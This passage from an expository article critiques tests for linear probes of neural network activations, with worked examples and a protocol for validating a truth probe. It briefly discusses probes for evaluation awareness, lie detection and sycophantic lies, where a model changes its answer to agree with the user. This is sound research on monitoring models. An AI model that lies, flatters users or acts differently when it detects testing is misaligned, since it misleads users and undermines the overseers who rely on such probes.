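Logistic regression's accuracy drops by almost 28 points, to just above chance, when the images have new backgrounds. Some of the drop may be because the edited images look unnatural, but the segmentation probe loses only about 4 points on them. The background therefore seems to account for much of logistic regression's accuracy, although even the best probe detects the objects poorly without it.

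Pooling reduced the VC dimension from 100,353 to 2,049, but logistic regression's hard accuracy rose by only 2 points. Difference-in-means did slightly worse than logistic regression on all four measures. Training on more images improved the accuracy of the logistic-regression probes but had little effect on difference-in-means. This is expected because difference-in-means gives rare counterexamples little influence.

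The other two measures are harder to interpret. Each position in a late layer draws on a large part of the image, so evidence at the object's position may still come from its surroundings. The robustness scores look high mainly because there are so many dimensions. A random direction in 100,352 dimensions detects nothing, yet it would score about 0.997 on average, higher than any of the unpooled probes.

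## Tests that tell a concept from its correlate

Replacing the background of a photograph tests whether a probe relies on that one correlate. Text usually has several possible correlates, such as length, format, wording and topic, and a researcher can rarely change one without changing others. Held-out accuracy won't show which correlate the probe uses because, by Lemma 3.1, a probe can use a correlate even when the concept alone would separate the classes. Other tests can help, but each detects only some errors.

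### Removing nuisance variables

A nuisance variable is a suspected correlate that the researcher can measure. To control for nuisance variables, the researcher can predict the activations from them by linear regression, subtract the prediction, and train the probe on what remains.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 5,120-dimensional activations. They gave the model 250 questions for each of three kinds of reasoning: deductive, inductive and abductive (inference to the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy in cross-validation. When they removed the effects of the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded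 that format explained all of the separation between the three kinds of reasoning.

However, the questions for each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset: LogiQA 2.0 for deductive, ARC-Challenge for inductive, and αNLI for abductive. The source therefore identifies the kind of reasoning exactly, so removing the source necessarily reduces the probe's accuracy to chance.

This follows from how logistic regression works. Removing the source gives all three classes the same average activation. When all the weights are zero, the slope of the loss with respect to one class's weights is proportional to the difference between that class's average activation and the overall average. With equal averages, every slope is zero, and because the loss is convex, zero weights are the best solution. The probe can then only guess. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which leaves small differences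 between the averages, but these are evidently too small for the probe to use.

The same thing would happen with any concept. If all the true sentences came from one dataset and all the false ones from another, removing the source would reduce a truth probe's accuracy to chance even if the network represented truth perfectly. The study shows that the original score of 100% was no evidence of separate representations for the three kinds of reasoning, but it can't show that such representations are absent. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed real signal, and suggest that future work remove only the option count and response length.

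In another, more informative check, their probe separated the deductive and inductive questions almost perfectly even though both types had four options, so the option count can't be the whole explanation. They also report that a classifier given only the option count had an accuracy of 33.3%. This looks like a mistake, because such a classifier could reach about 67% by identifying all the two-option abductive questions and half of the others.

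Nuisance removal works only if the concept and the nuisance variable sometimes differ. If their correlation is r, removing the nuisance variable leaves a share 1 − r² of the concept's variance. In the earlier example, "not" matched falsehood in 95% of sentences, so r is 0.9 and only 19% of the variance remains. In a balanced dataset, with "not" in half the true sentences and half the false ones, r is zero and no variance is lost. The regression also removes only the linear effects of the variables on the researcher's list, so any correlate missing from the list can remain.

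### A classifier that sees only the text

Another test is to train a classifier on simple features of the text, without the network's activations, and compare its accuracy with the probe's.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) applies this baseline to benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the questions later used to test it. A probe can look for contamination by trying to separate texts the model has probably seen from texts it has not. On WikiMIA, a popular dataset for this purpose, a classifier with no access to the model was about 86% accurate. The "seen" passages are older than the "unseen" ones, so they differ in topic and vocabulary. When both sets came from the same parts of the Pile, a large text collection, the classifier's accuracy was between 49% and 52%.

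In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found the same weakness in a dataset for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The "test" prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the "real use" prompts were requests from users. A classifier that only counted words separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993.

A strong text baseline doesn't prove that the probe uses the same features, but it means the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it uses others. A baseline at chance rules out only the features that the classifier could use, so the right comparison is the strongest of several text classifiers.

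The difference between a probe's accuracy and a text baseline's depends partly on the baseline's capacity, so it doesn't reliably measure how much of the probe's accuracy is genuine. In a simulation with no contamination, Braun tested whether the probe's best layer beat the text baseline. The test should have given a false positive 5% of the time, but the rate was 3% with 96 text features and 99% with 1,200. The larger baseline was harder to fit from a few hundred examples, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the probe looked better by comparison.

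A text baseline can also be too strong. A second language model could read each sentence and judge whether it is true, and matching its accuracy would be no mark against a truth probe. The baseline should use only features that the researcher would not accept as the concept. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the best score from such features the floor, and the best score from the full input the ceiling. The probe's position between them is

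(score − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

Garg applied text-only floors to four well-known studies that reported that language models represent geography, Othello boards, truth and their users' demographics. Some of the claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

### Untrained networks

If a probe does equally well on a network with random weights, its success does not depend on anything the network learned.

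*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, standard statistical methods found signals that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper produces a similar result with BERT, a language model, after randomizing all its weights. It averages the activations for each of 300 sentences from film reviews and finds principal components at many layers that correlate with whether the review is positive, at p < 0.05. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations. But a probe on the random network also predicts sentiment better than chance in cross-validation, and this result is not an accident of the sample.

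The paper proposes a formal test. The researcher randomises the network B times, trains a new probe each time, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one)/(B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper's appendix applies the test to three tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

- For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks.
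- For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the test used a small model called Pythia-160M and kept its trained token embeddings, randomising only the later layers. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The fully trained network was clearly better than the random ones by its final layers.

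A random network can support a sentiment probe because it gives each word its own random vector, and the average over a sentence contains a sum of these vectors. In 768 dimensions, the size of BERT's activations, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a linear probe can give "wonderful" a positive score and "boring" a negative one. Each layer adds its output to its input, so much of this information survives the random layers. The probe has found real information about sentiment, but the information was already in the words and the network did not compute it. For the same reason, a trained network that fails to beat random ones may still contain the information, as the paper points out for parts of speech.

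Randomising all the model's weights tests whether training matters, while randomising all but the embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything. The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations, but this is useless for most linear probes. Rotating w in the same way restores every score and leaves ‖w‖ unchanged, so logistic regression with the usual penalty on ‖w‖ makes the same predictions.

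The test can't expose correlates that a network learns. A random network contains no information about which statements are likely to appear in text, so a probe that detects likely statements instead of true ones would easily score higher on the trained network than on any random one.

### Transfer to new data

A transfer test involves training a probe on one dataset, domain or wording and testing it on another. This can expose a correlate that changes between the two, including one that the network learned. The cross-condition generalisation measure from neuroscience is a transfer test.

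In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements identified true ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements. A held-out test on only affirmative statements would have made layer 4 look as good as any later layer.

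Passing a transfer test is informative only if the suspected correlate changed between the training and test data. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for lies transferred perfectly between geography, science and history. The data came from a small Qwen model, which answered 12 questions per domain, once honestly and once dishonestly. The domains share little content, so the result rules out topic as an explanation. But if the same kind of prompt produced the lies in every domain, the probe could have detected the prompt instead. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, which also suggests that the signal takes little computation to find. The paper leaves transfer to other formats for future work.

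Noël's main experiment shows how much a prompt's wording can matter. Researchers often look for evaluation awareness by taking the difference in means between prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each framing and combined them in all 36 ways, always with the same task text. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37.

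The wording also affected conclusions about the models. With one pair of framings, evaluation awareness seemed to increase with size across four Qwen2.5 models (correlation +0.94). Changing only the "ordinary use" framing changed the correlation to −0.82. Four models is a very small sample, but Noël got similar slopes from separate halves of the test prompts, and found both positive and negative trends in two other model families.

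More examples with the same wording do not solve this problem. Noël measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably the scores distinguish models. With one wording, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

### What a failed transfer leaves undecided

Probes often fail to transfer. Bhandari and colleagues cite several reports of truth probes that do poorly on other datasets or become less accurate when the text is paraphrased or contains typing errors. These failures don't show that the network has no general representation of truth.

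In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and fiction, worked well on the other four. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all the datasets worked well on all of them.

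A probe can fail in a new domain even when a single direction encodes truth in both domains. For example, let y be +1 for true and −1 for false, and suppose the activations are (y, 2y) in one domain and (y, −2y) in another. The widest-margin probe for the first domain has weights proportional to (1, 2), so its score in the second domain is y − 4y = −3y, which always has the wrong sign. A probe trained on the second domain fails equally badly on the first. Training on both domains together finds the first coordinate, which encodes truth in both.

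A probe that succeeds after joint training on several domains also may not have found a feature they share. Suppose the activations are (y, 0) in one domain and (0, y) in the other, so the domains share no truth feature. A probe with weights (1, 1) still labels everything correctly, because it adds the two separate features. Ying and colleagues take their joint probe's success as proof that general truth directions exist. That is correct if any direction that works in every domain counts as general, but such a direction could be a sum of domain-specific features. A better test for a shared feature is to train on several domains and test on one left out of training.

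Comparing the directions of two probes doesn't settle the matter either. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. They explained 98% with a version that takes into account how the test activations vary:

w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)),

where w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it makes sense that it predicts transfer so well. Two probes can have nearly perpendicular weights and similar scores if they differ mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary.

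Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed directions from correct and incorrect answers to about 50 questions per task. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the directions for general science, biology and a test of common misconceptions were nearly perpendicular to one another. They interpret this as evidence that the model has separate notions of correctness. But choosing biology answers with the science direction was 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing the answers to which the model assigned the highest probability. The biology direction brought no improvement, perhaps because there were few biology questions and some were unclear. The low similarity may therefore be due more to noise in the biology direction than to how the model represents correctness.

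A transfer can fail for other reasons too:

- **The cut-off may be wrong.** If all activations in the new data shift along w, a probe can call every sentence true and have an accuracy of 50%, although its AUROC is still 1.
- **The labels may mean something else.** In one of Ying and colleagues' datasets, the prompt asks the model to act dishonestly, so a true statement counts as a lie. A good probe for literal truth ought to fail there.
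- **The format may have changed.** Armstrong and colleagues' science direction did not help to choose between free-form answers that the model had written. The direction came from short answers, and they suggest that the last token of a long answer has a very different activation.
- **The new data may contain less information.** Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several simulated studies. On a new distribution, the probe's R², the share of variance it explained, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe covered 78% of the distance from floor to ceiling before the change and 82% after it.

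When a probe fails on new data, training a second probe on that data helps narrow down why. If the second probe also fails, the information may be missing or hard to read linearly. If it succeeds, the first probe learned something that did not carry over, though the two kinds of data may still share a feature.

### Removing a direction

None of these tests shows whether the network uses the concept. For that, researchers change the activations while the network is running. To remove a direction, they scale w to length 1 and replace each activation h with

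h − (h·w)w.

Removing the direction w from the activations gives every activation a score of zero along w. If the network's performance on a relevant task then drops, researchers often conclude that it needed the concept, and if performance stays the same, that it did not. Jiang argues that neither conclusion is justified, because removing one direction usually doesn't remove the information.

Suppose the network stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can still recover y perfectly from the second coordinate. If the rest of the network reads only the second coordinate, its performance does not change, even though the network depends entirely on y. If it reads only the first, its performance collapses, even though y is still available.

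Jiang tested this on the state-tracking networks mentioned earlier by fitting a new probe after each removal. For the depth of nested brackets in a transformer, probe accuracy was 100% before and after. For parity, which is whether a sequence has contained an odd number of ones so far, accuracy went from 98.7% to 98.8% in Mamba, another type of network. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of its original value in 58 of 60 runs.

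Jiang then removed directions one at a time, fitting a new probe for each, until no linear probe did better than chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions had been removed. On parity and a task that combines permutations, removing one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%. So the networks did rely on information that had seemed unused in the first test.

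The comparison with random directions is essential. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by 31% to 64%, so a large drop from removing 100 of the probes' directions would have meant little. Jiang therefore also compared the effects of removing only 32 directions. In the transformer, removing the probes' directions reduced above-chance accuracy by 83%, compared with 4% for random ones.

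Repeated removal erases only what a linear probe can read. In larger pretrained models, it often reached its limit before probe accuracy fell to chance. In one run, linear probes could no longer read parity after 23 removals, but the network still solved the task. The network may have used a nonlinear form of the information or recovered it elsewhere.

Removing a probe's direction also can't distinguish a concept from a correlate that the network uses. Determining whether a sentence is true requires processing "not", so removing a negation probe's direction could make the network's answers less accurate, just as removing a truth direction would.

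### Adding a direction

A steering test adds a multiple of w to the activations and checks whether the output changes as expected. The minimum comparison is adding a random vector of the same length, because any large change to the activations can disrupt a network.

Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B from one kind of reasoning towards another on questions it had answered wrongly. The model then answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% when it was steered along 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. They conclude that the reasoning directions have no functional role, but the experiment used at most 15 questions, far too few to rule out a moderate effect.

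A probe that predicts well may not be good for steering. When Ying and colleagues steered a model with domain-specific truth directions, it became more confident in correct answers. Steering with the direction that predicted truth across all domains slightly reduced performance.

Successful steering is also limited evidence that a probe has found the concept rather than a correlate. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the widest-margin probe had equal weights on the two. Adding the probe's direction to an activation increases both equally, so a change in the output could come from either. Comparing the result with steering along random directions would not distinguish them. A more useful test is to steer with the suspected correlate's own direction and see whether the output changes in the same way.

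### A protocol for 100 sentences

Suppose the researcher from the running example can choose the 100 training sentences for a truth probe on 4,096-dimensional activations. That choice can provide most of the protection against the probe learning a correlate of truth instead of truth itself.

1. **Balance the sentences.** Choose 25 cities and write four sentences about each: "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Japan", which are true, and "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in France", which are false. Take the wrong country from the next city on the list, and for the last city use the country of the first. Each city, each country and the word "not" then appear equally often in true and false sentences.

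2. **Write a separate test set.** Use 185 new cities, which gives 740 sentences. The four sentences about a city count as one independent example, so the margin of error is about ±0.1. Choose the layer and the penalty by cross-validation on the training cities, keeping each city in one fold, and use the test set once.

3. **Ignore training accuracy.** It could be 100% even with random labels. A control task with a random label for each city would add little, because the test cities are new.

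4. **Run the text baselines.** The average word counts are the same for true and false sentences, so logistic regression on them has nothing to learn, for the same reason that the reasoning probe fell to chance. Other baselines should include sentence length, character sequences and the probability that the model assigns to the sentence. If any of them does clearly better than 50%, the sentences need rewriting.

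5. **Report accuracy with and without "not".** The table below gives the results to expect from probes that detect different things perfectly. Splitting the test set by both truth and negation gives four groups of 185 sentences, with a margin of about ±0.12 that holds for all four at once.

| What the probe detects | All sentences | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 100% | 100% |
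| The word "not" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whether the city and country belong together | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Truth, but only in sentences without "not" | 75% | 100% | 50% |

6. **Compare with untrained networks.** Randomise the layers 20 times, keep the trained embeddings, and repeat the whole procedure each time, including the choice of layer. Accuracy should be close to 50%, because a random network has no way to work out which country a new city is in.

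7. **Test transfer.** Write balanced sentences about animals in a different format, and report both accuracy and AUROC. Run the text baselines on the same transfer, and train a second probe on the animal sentences for comparison. If transfer fails but the second probe works, train on both topics and test on a third.

8. **Intervene only to support a claim about use.** Ask the model whether each test sentence is true, remove the probe's direction, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from random directions. Then fit a new probe and check it on held-out sentences.

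The 100 training sentences are too few for repeated removal. Logistic regression with the usual penalty finds a w in the span of the training activations. This span has at most 100 dimensions, and each removal eliminates one. After at most 100 removals, every training activation is zero and no probe can learn anything from them. But new sentences still have components in the other 3,996 or more dimensions, and these could contain all the information about truth that the researcher meant to remove.

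A probe that passes every step could still be detecting what people commonly believe, because what most people believe about where Paris is happens to be true. To separate common belief from truth, the researcher needs false sentences that many people believe, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" (the capital is Canberra). If the model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital but the probe labels the Sydney sentence true, the probe is probably detecting common belief.
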